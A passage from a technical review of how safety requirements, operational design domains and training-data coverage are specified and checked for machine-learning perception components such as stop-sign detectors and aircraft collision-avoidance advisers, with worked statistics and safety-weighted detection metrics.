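Pai then asks how many test images would show that the detector has reached the goal. Let ε be the acceptable difference between the measured and true miss rates, and δ the acceptable risk of a larger difference. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, gives the number of independent samples as

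η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Pai takes ε = 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ = 0.001, which gives 26,393 samples. This figure is pessimistic because the inequality assumes nothing about how the data are distributed. Pai notes that a normal approximation could reduce it. With the same ε and δ, the approximation gives about 6,800. The samples must be independent, so 12 images from one approach do not count as 12 samples.

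### When the misses come together

Pai concedes that the independence assumption is false, because the images are successive frames of one scene and whatever hides a sign in one frame is likely to hide it in the next. Pai still defends the assumption because it is used only to set the requirements, and testers must later check the component against those requirements on real, correlated sequences. The requirements also follow mathematically from the target, so in Pai's view a component that meets them meets the target "by construction".

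This defence works only if the testers check the right requirement. Pai's list begins with the target itself, fewer than 2 failures in 10,000 taxi operations. A component shown to meet that target is good enough, however its errors are distributed. But a team that trains a model on single images will aim for the miss rate of 0.1, and a detector can achieve that rate and still fall far short of the target.

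These figures are illustrative and do not come from Pai. Suppose 1% of approaches take place in fog, where the detector misses the sign in 60% of images. On all other approaches it misses the sign in 9.5%. Within each approach the images are still independent.

| Condition | Share of approaches | Miss rate per image | Chance of failing to confirm the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 1% | 0.6 | 0.665 |
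| No fog | 99% | 0.095 | 0.00004 |
| All approaches | 100% | 0.1 | 0.0067 |

The average miss rate is 0.1, as required, but the system fails in 67 of 10,000 approaches, about 33 times the target. Nearly all the failures happen in fog. Pai's formula assumes that misses are independent of one another, but here they have a common cause. After three misses in a row, the probability that the aircraft is in fog has risen from 1% to about 72%, and more misses are likely.

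A test on 26,393 randomly chosen images would not reveal the problem, because it measures the average, which is acceptable. Pai also limits the share of misses within one set of 12 images to 0.187, which is closer to what matters. But that limit is hard to apply to individual approaches, because even a detector that satisfied every assumption would exceed it about one time in nine.

Testers can do better by measuring failures over whole approaches. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2 in 10,000, they would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a failure, with fog occurring as often as it does in operation. Alternatively, engineers can set a separate requirement for each condition. In the illustration, reducing the miss rate in fog to 0.25 would bring the overall failure rate to about 0.00018, just within the target. The training team can act on a requirement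 like this, but only if someone has identified fog as a relevant condition and knows how often it occurs.

The same problem affects the validation of requirements. AMLAS suggests either expert review or a simulation of a system that meets the requirements. The braking system will look safe if the simulated detector misses 10% of images at random, but not if the same number of misses occur mostly in fog.

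### Writing down the conditions

A condition such as "medium fog" is of little use to a tester until someone defines it. For driving, published taxonomies supply the definitions. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a specification published by BSI, divides operating conditions into scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as weather and light; and dynamic elements, such as traffic and the vehicle's own speed.

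Many of the conditions are defined in measurable units. Rain is light below 2.5 mm an hour, moderate up to 7.6 and heavy up to 50. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux and night less than 1. Fog is measured by the distance over which the air reduces a beam of light to 5% of its strength. Engineers can compare this distance directly with the stop-sign requirement, SR1, which applies over 80 metres. If the fog measure is also 80 metres, only 5% of a beam remains at that distance. The measure suits cameras, but sensors that use other wavelengths may respond differently to the same fog.

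In one of Khastgir's examples, the ODD for a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park permits wind up to 15 m/s, rain up to 10 mm an hour, and light or moderate snow, but excludes ice, floods and potholes. Even numerical limits like the one for rain need care, because rain varies within seconds and over tens of metres, so the car may briefly drive through much heavier rain than the average at the nearest gauge.

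A developer who names a broad category such as "roundabouts" must handle everything in it, including mini and double roundabouts, with and without traffic lights. Developers can write the ODD as a checklist or as text. A checklist is easier to complete, but it may not capture dependencies, such as permission to use motorways only when it isn't raining. For the stop-sign detector, a dependency between speed and rain could justify the 80 metres.

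Khastgir's document became the basis for the international standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which has rules for inclusions, exclusions and conditional statements. BSI's *PAS 1883:2025* (2025) is now a guide to applying that standard. None of these documents supplies the operational profile, which has to come from other sources, such as weather records. Pai, writing for aviation, lists a careful account of how probable the inputs are among the key requirements of an ODD.

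### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

Experts can usually list the relevant quantities and their ranges, but find it harder to describe how those quantities constrain each other, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) therefore derives the ODD from records of operation.

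In their method, every recorded condition xᵢ becomes the centre of a bell-shaped function αᵢ(x), which is 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions combine into an overall affinity:

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

A new condition x belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a threshold. The developers set the threshold using held-out recorded conditions, so that only a chosen share of valid conditions, say 10%, falls outside the ODD. If they know of conditions that do not belong, the algorithm narrows the nearby functions until those conditions are excluded.

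Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose correct ODD they already knew. They used 622,110 observed states for vertical manoeuvres and 385,925 for horizontal ones. The method was cautious. More than 99% of the test points it accepted belonged to the ODD, but at the chosen threshold it recognised only 59% of the valid points for vertical manoeuvres and 46% for horizontal ones, because the observed states did not cover large parts of the permitted range.

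The new method was much better at leaving out gaps in the data than a convex hull, the simplest shape that encloses all the points. In one test, the hull wrongly accepted 55% of points from an excluded region. The new method accepted 4%, and fewer than 1% once it had examples of what to exclude.

Christensen and colleagues say that the result shows where data are dense, which may differ from where the system is safe. The derived ODD can include dangerous conditions that were recorded and leave out harmless ones that were not. A developer who derives the ODD from the training data also loses an independent check on those data, since they will appear to cover the ODD almost by definition. For example, if the test drives all took place in summer, the derived ODD will not include fog, and the data will still appear complete. Christensen and colleagues present the method as a support for expert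 judgement, and it cannot replace that judgement.

### Who decides that the description is complete?

ISO accepts that in practice no ODD will cover every attribute or event of the place where a vehicle operates. It distinguishes the ODD from the *target operational domain*, which describes the conditions the vehicle will actually encounter and often extends beyond the ODD.

Under ISO 34503, the developer writes the ODD, and before deployment someone should compare it with the requirements of stakeholders, who can include regulators, local authorities and users. For example, a city that buys a shuttle service can write its own description and check the manufacturer's against it.

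The United Nations rules for driverless vehicles divide the work in a similar way. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global technical regulation, explains that the manufacturer describes the ODD and makes the safety case. Authorities assess the evidence and may demand audits or further tests. The draft includes no numerical performance thresholds, so a manufacturer must propose its own equivalent of the 95% or the 0.1 and defend it. The rules also still lack a common taxonomy for ODDs, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists among the topics that the first versions did not address. Two manufacturers could therefore describe the same foggy valley in different terms, which would make it harder for an authority to notice what either has left out.

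None of these procedures tests for completeness, and Paterson and colleagues say that how to assure a complete ODD is still being researched. They recommend that safety engineers and machine learning developers work out the description together, so that neither group relies on assumptions the other knows to be wrong. A team that applied AMLAS to a system for recommending sepsis treatment found this joint work the hard part, because clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what an unsafe treatment was before they could write any requirement for the model.

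Pai would go further and treat a model's failure on unusual inputs as a sign that the ODD was inadequate, much as aviation treats fragile software as a fault in its requirements. This gives engineers a reason to include abnormal and extreme inputs from the start, but it also makes them rely heavily on the ODD, which is never quite finished. Paterson and colleagues report that an AMLAS project on prostate cancer diagnosis had to revisit its hazard analysis after the system entered clinical use. The software could correctly identify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the diseased tissue, a hazard that nobody had identified during design.

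## What must training data show about the operating context, and how is it checked?

A stop-sign detector can learn about fog only from foggy images. Once engineers have included fog in the requirements, they must check whether the data are complete, with fog appearing both alone and together with darkness or rain, and representative, with fog appearing as often as it does on the road. Regulators ask for both properties but mostly leave developers to decide how to measure them.

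### Binding law, guidance and drafts

The European Union's AI Act is the broadest binding text. Under Article 10, the training, validation and test data of a high-risk system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for the system's purpose. Under Article 10(4), the data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system. A developer who collects data in one country and sells the system in another must therefore account for differences between the two settings. Article 10 sets no measure or threshold for these requirements. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its obligations apply in phases (European Union Aviation Safety Agency [EASA], 2026).

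The Act applies to aviation indirectly, through changes to the EU's basic aviation law. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the part of the Act that contains Article 10. A second proposal, planned for 2026, was to add them to the rules for each area of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Neither proposal is binding until adopted.

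In the meantime, applicants can use the agency's concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance. Issue 02 dates from March 2024. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment, which extends the guidance to more kinds of AI and to systems that work without a human present. Five items in Issue 02 matter most here:

- DA-04: the applicant writes down requirements for the quality of the data, including completeness and representativeness, and records where the data came from.
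- DM-07-2: the data follow the distribution prescribed for the inputs. EASA suggests standard statistical tests for checking this.
- DM-07-5: the test data are independent of the training and validation data.
- DM-08: the test data cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness".
- LM-16: the evidence covers pairs of ODD parameters in combination.

EASA does not define the "necessary level" in DM-08.

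The matching industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, is still a draft. EUROCAE, which develops aviation standards in Europe, is writing it with its American counterpart, SAE International. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. The slides in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, while the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gives 31 December 2026.

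Other industries also rely on voluntary documents. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI in road vehicles, in 2024. In medicine, the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts issued guiding principles in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published its own version in 2025. Under both sets of principles, data should represent the intended patients.

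### Five data requirements for a stop-sign detector

AMLAS shows what such general demands look like for one component. Paterson and colleagues group data requirements under relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness, and write five for the stop-sign detector:

- DR1: the images are sufficiently representative of those from the car's own camera.
- DR2: all the road signs in the images are signs found on UK roads.
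- DR3: each labelled box contains the whole stop sign, even where something hides part of it.
- DR4: there are equal numbers of samples for every sign in the Highway Code.
- DR5: there are samples for each viable combination of the six features in the robustness requirement (rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs).

In their example, the available data are inadequate, so the team modifies them. The images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that British drivers never see. It merges the rare warnings about particular kinds of wildlife into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs. There are too few images of heavy rain, so it adds artificial ones.

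Some of these repairs are weaker than they look. After the German signs are removed, most of the remaining signs still stand on the right-hand side of the road, whereas British drivers look for them on the left. For DR1, the team argues that its camera has the same resolution as the car's and comparable performance. That may be true on a clear day, but lenses and sensors can differ in how they handle glare or darkness. In the retina experiment described earlier, ten models that agreed closely on familiar images varied more on images from a new type of camera.

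### 1,728 combinations or 183 pairs

DR5 is the most demanding of the five. Rain, fog and glare have four values each, and the other three features have three, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. Only "viable" combinations count, which reduces this number, and someone who knows the roads has to decide which ones are viable. For example, if "glare" means glare from the sun, its three angles can't occur in the dark, which removes 432 combinations and leaves 1,296. But if it includes the headlights of oncoming cars, all 432 must stay.

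One image per combination would show only that the team had sampled each one. To show with 95% confidence that the detector finds more than 90% of signs in a given combination, testers need at least 29 independent signs and no misses, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.05. Testing all 1,728 combinations this way would take at least 50,112 signs, many of them in conditions that rarely occur together.

*Pairwise coverage* is much cheaper. It requires every pair of values from two different features to appear somewhere in the data, for example heavy rain with a damaged sign. There are 183 such pairs:

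- 3 × 16 = 48 between two features with four values each
- 9 × 12 = 108 between a feature with four values and one with three
- 3 × 9 = 27 between two features with three values each

A single image contains 15 pairs of feature values, because six features can be paired in 15 ways. Pairwise coverage requires at least 16 images, since rain and fog alone have 16 combinations. A data set based on a design known as an orthogonal array could achieve it with 25 images, less than 1.5% of the 1,728 combinations.

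Pairwise coverage reduces the number of images needed, but it can miss conditions that do harm only when three or more coincide. Paterson and colleagues mention that the combination of fog, low light and a partly hidden sign is hard for human drivers or earlier automated systems. A team can cover every pair of these conditions with a partly hidden sign in daytime fog, a fully visible sign in fog at night, and a partly hidden sign on a clear night. The detector may cope with all three images and still fail when the conditions occur together, because each condition removes some of the contrast or detail it depends on. The six features have 847 combinations of three values. Each image contains 20 of them, so 25 images can include at most 500.

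A reasonable compromise is to require all pairs and add the larger combinations that experts consider dangerous, though this depends on someone thinking of the right combinations. Paterson and colleagues do something similar for verification by adding images at the extremes of each range and combinations known to be difficult.

### Two million records that cover 2.6% of the space

How far an ordinary data set can fall short became clear when a team at the German Aerospace Center counted. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, examined simulation data for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They took DM-08 to require every relevant combination. (In a companion study, the same group describes LM-16 as a requirement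 for pairs, so even specialists can draw different standards from EASA's guidance.)

The inputs to VerticalCAS are the difference in altitude between the aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest, and the previous advice. The team divided each input's range into bins, such as one-second steps of time, and counted how many combinations of bins contained at least one record.

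| Set of combinations | Number |
|---|---|
| All five inputs | 55,296,000 |
| After leaving out the previous advice and fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed | 192,000 |
| After also removing encounters judged impossible or uncritical | 76,416 |
| Of these, covered by the data | 2,001 (2.62%) |

The data had 1.97 million rows. Most of them repeated conditions that other rows already covered, because they came from earlier experiments that were not designed for coverage.

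One of the rules that removed encounters follows from physics. A near collision means a vertical gap of less than 100 feet. If the other aircraft flies level and the pilot's own can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet a minute, or about 53 feet a second, then the largest altitude difference that can still lead to a near collision in τ seconds is

h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3 × τ) feet.

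Ten seconds before the closest point, the limit is 633 feet, so a state with a gap of 1,200 feet can be left out. At about 26 seconds or more before that point, the limit reaches 1,500 feet, the edge of the range studied, so no state is excluded. Engineers can check a rule like this without knowing how often any encounter occurs.

Other reductions are harder to defend. The largest, from 55 million to 192,000, comes from ignoring the previous advice and assuming that the other aircraft flies level, as it did in the simulations. Real aircraft climb and descend, and when both do, the vertical gap between them can close twice as fast. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. A wrong instruction could turn these aircraft back towards each other, so a safety engineer might want to test these encounters. Stefani and colleagues write that their reduction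 discards no safety-relevant combination, but this depends on the other aircraft flying level and on separating aircraft continuing to separate.

Coverage also depends on the width of the bins. Halving the width of every bin for three inputs multiplies the number of combinations by eight, so a data set that looked complete may then cover only a fraction of them. Wide bins raise coverage but can hide a dangerous region within a bin. The team proposes narrower bins where small differences affect safety, though it used uniform bins in this study.

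For a simulated system, the most useful result is the list of missing combinations, because engineers can turn each into a new scenario and run it. A camera team with the same list would have to wait for the right weather or generate the images, which a later section examines. Image labels also describe the input far less completely than the five numbers that make up VerticalCAS's entire input. Two images labelled "medium fog, dark, 10% obscured" can differ in millions of pixels.

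### Checking the proportions

Proportions matter because statistical guarantees depend on them. In objective LM-04, EASA asks applicants to bound the *generalisation gap*, the difference between the error measured in development and the error expected in operation. The bound takes the form

P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ,

where ε is the gap the applicant can tolerate and δ is the risk that the real gap is larger. Such bounds assume that the data were drawn from the same distribution as the inputs in use.

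Bounds based on the training data are usually too loose to help. The formula that EASA gives as an example depends on the *VC dimension* d, a measure of how complex the family of models is. With n training examples, the gap is below

√{[d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n}.

For an illustrative d of one million and a billion training images, the bound is still about 9 percentage points, and many networks are more complex. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too large without an unreasonable amount of data, and suggests using a large separate test set instead. That test set must be representative for the result to hold in operation.

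ForMuLA, a 2023 report by EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, describes the first attempt to check representativeness in an EASA project. The project used a model that predicts a component's remaining useful life. The engineers specified a bell curve for how long an aircraft should spend in each phase of flight, then tested whether the data matched it. They checked completeness by dividing the ODD into categories, such as type of mission and operating environment, and looking at a chart of the results.

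The main test in ForMuLA was the *chi-squared test*. Testers divide a parameter's range into k bins. The target distribution gives each bin a share pᵢ of the n samples, so the expected number in bin i is n × pᵢ. If the observed number is Oᵢ, then

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − n pᵢ)² / (n pᵢ).

If χ² exceeds a limit that depends on the number of bins, the testers conclude that the data do not follow the target. ForMuLA's engineers found that the test could reject data that looked right on a chart. Changing the significance level changed the result, and the test was unreliable when some bins had few samples.

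The German team had the opposite problem in its companion study, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), which used so many samples that the test rejected everything. Suppose that 1% of driving takes place in fog, and 1.02% of the images in a data set show it. With 10,000 images, 102 are foggy instead of 100, χ² is 0.04, and the data pass. With two million images, 20,400 are foggy instead of 20,000. The proportions are the same, but χ² is now about 8, twice the limit of 3.84, so the data fail. Nobody would expect a difference of 0.02 percentage points to affect safety, but the test checks for any difference at all, and with enough samples it nearly always finds one.

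Stefani and colleagues therefore turned to two measures of how large the difference is. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* compares the target shares pᵢ with the observed shares qᵢ:

D = Σ pᵢ × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ).

D is zero when the shares match. It grows quickly when the data lack something that the target contains, and would be infinite for an empty bin, so the team assigns each empty bin a share of one in a million. *Cramér's V*, in the form they use, removes the effect of sample size from χ²:

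V = √(χ² / n).

In the fog illustration V is 0.002 for both data sets. EASA sets no limits for either measure, so the team proposed its own:

| Rating | D | V |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

A parameter passes if every bin contains at least one sample and both measures are within the tolerance for that parameter, for example "good" or better.

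### Results for collision avoidance

Each parameter needs a target distribution. Stefani and colleagues prefer to base it on records from real operation, then on a trusted simulation, then on an assumption from physics, and last on expert judgement or existing standards. Engineers document the choice, and if none of these sources is available, they flag the parameter as undefined. The team applied this method to VerticalCAS and its counterpart for horizontal manoeuvres, where it had no suitable real data and relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions.

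| Parameter | Target | Bins with data | D | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vertical system* | | | | |
| Altitude difference | Bell curve | 90% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.168 (good) |
| Own vertical speed | Bell curve | 64% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.236 (moderate) |
| Time to closest point | Uniform | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
| *Horizontal system* | | | | |
| Distance | Uniform | 100% | 0.024 (excellent) | 0.021 (excellent) |
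| Bearing | Uniform | 99% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.278 (moderate) |
| Relative heading | Uniform | 95% | 1.16 (fail) | 0.556 (fail) |
| Other aircraft's speed | Uniform | 100% | 0.044 (excellent) | 0.020 (excellent) |
| Time to closest point | Uniform | 100% | 0.002 (excellent) | 0.006 (excellent) |

Four parameters pass and four fail. Bearing shows most clearly why proportions should be measured as well as coverage, because 99% of its bins contain data but its divergence is far above the limit.

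The V column needs caution because its values do not fit the published formula. For the vertical system's time to closest point, V is 0.0013, so with at most 1.97 million samples, χ² = V² × n would be about 3. With 100 bins, the test rejects a parameter only when χ² is above about 123, yet the team reports that it rejected this one decisively. Most of the values make more sense if the calculation also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one, which would fit a remark about degrees of freedom in the paper's discussion. In that case, the published formula would give values about ten times larger for parameters with 100 bins. The altitude difference would score about 1.7 and fail instead of being rated "good", and the distance would drop from "excellent" to "moderate". The D values are not affected.

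The failures may also be due more to the targets than to the data. Most samples have an altitude difference within 500 feet of zero, whereas the assumed bell curve extends across the whole range of ±2,800 feet. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that realistic encounters cluster at small differences, so adding data to match the bell curve might make the data set less like real traffic. For a car, weather records could provide a better target for rain and fog, but probably not for how often a branch hides a sign.

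### A data set can pass and still have almost no fog

The proposed thresholds do little to catch a data set that almost entirely lacks a rare condition. For the earlier example of a road with fog 1% of the time, a data set of two million images should include 20,000 foggy ones. If it includes only one, every bin still contains a sample, D is about 0.09 and V is about 0.10. The data therefore counts as "good" on both measures, and the parameter can pass. In the previous section's runway illustration, fog was also present in 1% of approaches and caused nearly all the failures.

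Both measures add up differences over the whole distribution, so, as with the average error, a condition that makes up 1% of it can contribute only a little. Stefani and colleagues recognise part of the problem and suggest replacing the rule of one sample per bin with a minimum number based on statistical power. They also want tighter limits for parameters that matter more to safety. A minimum count for each dangerous condition would fix the fog example and be easy to explain to an assessor.

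The method also checks each parameter separately. If half of all driving is at night and 1% is in fog, a data set in which all the fog occurs by day can match both targets. The completeness check is meant to catch this, but a single sample of fog at night is enough to pass it.

### Mirroring normal use or collecting dangers

Completeness and representativeness can conflict. Suppose a team collects ten images for each of the 1,728 combinations, or 17,280 images. A quarter of them, 4,320, show heavy fog. If the real road has heavy fog 1% of the time, the team would need 432,000 images in total for those 4,320 to make up 1% of the data set. If it keeps only the 17,280, the data set fails the representativeness check, with D at about 1.2 against a target of 97% clear air and 1% for each level of fog.

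The German procedure checks representativeness first and completeness second, because adding data to correct the proportions changes which combinations are present. But adding the missing combinations also changes the proportions, so the team then has to check representativeness again. If the list of rare combinations is long, a data set of reasonable size may never pass both checks.

The requirements conflict less if each data set serves a different purpose. Paterson and colleagues ask for training data that are balanced and complete. Developers can also keep the natural proportions and give rare examples more weight, a choice discussed in a later section. For verification, Paterson and colleagues ask for data that over-represent difficult but realistic cases, and these data need not be balanced or complete. They say an independent team should collect the verification data "using an adversarial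 mindset".

Verification data of this kind do not directly show how often the system will fail, since they contain far too many hard cases. Testers can calculate it by measuring the failure rate in each condition and combining the rates according to the operational profile:

overall failure rate = Σ (share of condition c in use) × (failure rate in condition c).

This sum produced the overall failure rate in the runway illustration. A random sample of 15,000 approaches would include about 150 in fog, which would give an estimate of the failure rate in fog with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If the team deliberately collects 1,500 foggy approaches, the standard error falls to about 1 point.

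The calculation depends on an accurate profile and includes only the conditions that someone listed. If fog is present on 2% of approaches instead of 1%, the overall failure rate roughly doubles. A team therefore still needs a test set sampled at random from real operation, which can contain conditions nobody listed, such as the X-rays with inverted colours at Mount Sinai. A sensible approach is to train on an enriched set, measure the overall failure rate on a random sample of real use, and measure the rate in each dangerous condition on a collection of hard cases. To meet DM-08, which covers both completeness and representativeness, a team could submit both test sets and report their results separately.

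The two test sets have to stay independent of training. For safety-related uses, EASA requires that the test data share no data points with the training and validation data. This rule is too weak by itself for video, because two frames a thirtieth of a second apart count as different data points but show almost the same scene. Each drive, or better still each road, should be used only for training or only for testing. EASA also prefers real data for testing, with artificial data as a supplement, for example at the edge of an aircraft's flight envelope. It warns that if a team changes the data or the training after a failed test, the test set may no longer be valid and the team may need a new one. Collecting a new test set can be the largest cost when the conditions it must cover are rare.

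### Does higher coverage make models safer?

In the German studies, the team measured coverage and proportions in existing data, but did not test whether filling the gaps and retraining the networks would change the number of collisions. Stefani and colleagues call coverage "necessary but not sufficient for safety". They compare it with ordinary software testing, where running a faulty line of code reveals the fault only if the error changes the program's state and then reaches the output. Likewise, a record in a bin shows that the system was tried in that condition, but its advice may still have been wrong.

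The pneumonia experiment by Zech and colleagues comes closer to a test, although they designed it for another purpose. Each of their five data sets contained all four combinations of hospital and diagnosis. Even in the most unbalanced set, about ten of one hospital's 10,000 patients (0.1%) had pneumonia. By the measures in this section, the five sets have the same coverage, and each parameter on its own has the same distribution. Yet only the model trained on the balanced set maintained its performance at a new hospital.

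The sets differed in how strongly the hospital was correlated with the diagnosis. Counting filled bins or checking each parameter separately cannot reveal this. A team could detect such a correlation by comparing the share of positive cases across hospitals, cameras or weather conditions, which takes much less work than filling 1,728 combinations.

Other evidence is harder to interpret. BiT, an image-recognition network trained on 300 million extra images, did far better than ResNet-50 on degraded photographs, but it was also a larger network, and nobody selected its images to fill gaps in an operational design domain. A direct experiment would keep the model and the number of images fixed, vary only how well the images cover the domain, and compare failures on independent data from real operation. It would need several random seeds, since models trained on identical data can perform differently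 in fog.

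## How can training be told which errors are dangerous?

Even if a data set includes all the foggy nights an assessor asks for, ordinary training gives a missed stop sign at a fast junction the same weight as one in an empty car park. To change this, engineers have to assign larger penalties to more dangerous errors. They can use these penalties to choose between trained models or build them into the loss function.

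### The price of a miss

A detector that answers yes or no can either miss a real sign or raise a false alarm. *Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of real signs that it finds. *Specificity* is the share of cases without a sign in which it reports nothing.

Lowering the threshold on the detector's confidence score trades misses for false alarms. The *ROC curve* plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every threshold, and the AUC from the X-ray studies is the area under this curve. The AUC contains neither the cost of an error nor the frequency of signs. The expected cost contains both. If a share π of N cases contains a sign, then

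expected cost = N × [π × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm].

Suppose the penalty is 20 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. Model A has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.90, and model B has 0.85 and 0.99.

| Cases with a sign | Model | Misses per 1,000 cases | False alarms per 1,000 cases | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | A | 5 | 90 | 190 |
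| 10% | B | 15 | 9 | 309 |
| 1% | A | 0.5 | 99 | 109 |
| 1% | B | 1.5 | 9.9 | about 40 |

Model A's errors do less total harm than model B's when more than about 4.3% of cases contain a sign. Below that, model B's do less. This threshold depends on how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm. Even if only 1% of cases contain a sign, A's errors do less total harm when a miss is more than 89 times as harmful as a false alarm.

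A and B could also be a single model with two thresholds. If its scores are accurate probabilities, reporting a sign whenever the probability exceeds 1/(1 + 20), or about 4.8%, minimizes the expected weighted error.

Developers can apply the same 20-to-1 weighting in training by multiplying the loss on every real sign by 20. Suppose a sign is present in a share q of the cases that look alike to the model. With the usual logarithmic loss, weighted training then pushes the model's output towards 20q/(20q + 1 − q), which is above one half exactly when q is above 1/21. For a model flexible enough to fit the data well, this has the same effect as lowering the threshold. The weighting also distorts the probabilities, so a true 10% comes out as 69%. A decision component that combines the output with other sensors would have to correct for that.

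Weights are more useful when they differ between errors of the same kind. In the earlier braking example, a single weight for all misses treats the harmless miss on a dry road the same as the dangerous one on a slippery road.

### Errors that change the planned path

*Planner-centric* evaluation judges how serious a detection error is by its effect on the planner, the component that decides where the car goes. Testers run the planner twice on the same scene, once with the true positions of all objects and once with the detector's output, and compare the resulting plans. The plan should change a lot if the detector missed a car in the lane ahead, and not at all if the missed car was behind a wall. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) proposed such a measure in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* and found that people agreed with it significantly more often than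 with existing detection metrics.

How much an error counts then depends on the planner. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) warns that scores are comparable only if they come from the same planner, so a team that replaces its planner has to evaluate its detectors again.

Agreement with human judges does not show that a measure predicts collisions. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) tested how well several measures do so in the driving simulator CARLA. They trained eight designs of lidar detector, saved each one halfway through training and at the end, and ran all 16 with the same planner on 36 routes. Ignoring sign, the correlation with the number of collisions was 0.90 for ordinary average precision and 0.77 for a simple planner-centric measure, the average distance between the two planned paths. With only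 16 related detectors, the difference is weak evidence that average precision predicts collisions better, and the team did not test Philion's measure. Still, the result does not support relying on planner-centric measures alone.

Schreier and colleagues got better results from a cruder adjustment, which weighted each object by the inverse of its distance from the car. This raised the correlation between average precision and collisions to 0.955, but lowered the correlation with CARLA's overall driving score because the weighting favours defensive cars that complete less of their route.

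### Too far is worse than too near

The danger of an error also depends on whether it places an object too near or too far away. Suppose a truck 4 metres long is centred 10 metres ahead, so that its rear is 8 metres away. One detector places the box a metre too near and another places it a metre too far. Both boxes have an IoU of 0.6, but the near box may make the car brake a little early, while the far box makes the planner treat the rear metre of the truck as free road.

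Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, evaluate and train detectors with this asymmetry in mind. Their measure, *Uncompromising Spatial Constraints* (USC), sets two conditions. In the camera's view the predicted box must cover the true one, and seen from above it must not be farther away. The score is

USC = IoGT × ADR.

IoGT is the share of the true box, in the camera's view, that the predicted box covers. ADR compares distances at three points: the nearest point of the box and its visible left and right corners. For each point it takes min(1, true distance / predicted distance), and then the geometric mean of the three. (The 2026 paper prints "max" instead of "min", which contradicts its own explanation that ADR reaches 1 when no point is too far away.)

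The near box in the truck example scores 1. The far box looks smaller, so it covers about 79% of the truck's image, and its distance ratio is about 0.89, which gives a USC of 0.70.

A detector could get a perfect USC by placing every box directly in front of the bumper, as Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) concede in *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*. They therefore average USC with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) to get NDS-USC. NDS combines average precision with errors in position, size, direction and speed. (nuScenes is a public collection of 1,000 driving scenes.)

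To check the measure, the team simulated automated parking in Prescan. A pedestrian crosses the car's path, and the car brakes fully if it detects an object within its braking range. The team ran the simulation 100 times with each of twelve camera-based detectors.

| Measure | Correlation with collision rate (absolute value) |
|---|---|
| Mean average precision | 0.699 |
| NDS | 0.806 |
| NDS-USC | 0.925 |

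The ranking is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Ten of the twelve detectors are retrained versions of one model, PGD. Even if all twelve were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 0.75 to 0.98 for NDS-USC and from 0.43 to 0.94 for NDS. The test also counts only collisions, not needless braking, which favors a measure that does not penalize boxes placed too near.

### Putting the near side into the loss

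USC stays at 1 once a box meets both conditions, so it can't rank two safe boxes. For training, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, proposed a graded version of IoU that gives more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car. Each point (x, y) of the true box receives the weight

ω(x, y) = [ρ(centre) / ρ(x, y)]^α,

where ρ is the distance from the car and α sets the strength of the effect. For the truck, with α = 2, the weight is 1.56 at the near end and 0.69 at the far end. If the truck were centred 50 metres away, the weights would be 1.09 and 0.92, so the measure would be almost the same as ordinary IoU. EC-IoU is the weighted area of the overlap, divided by the weighted area of the true box plus the area of the predicted box that lies outside it. The two boxes with the same IoU of 0.6 now score differently:

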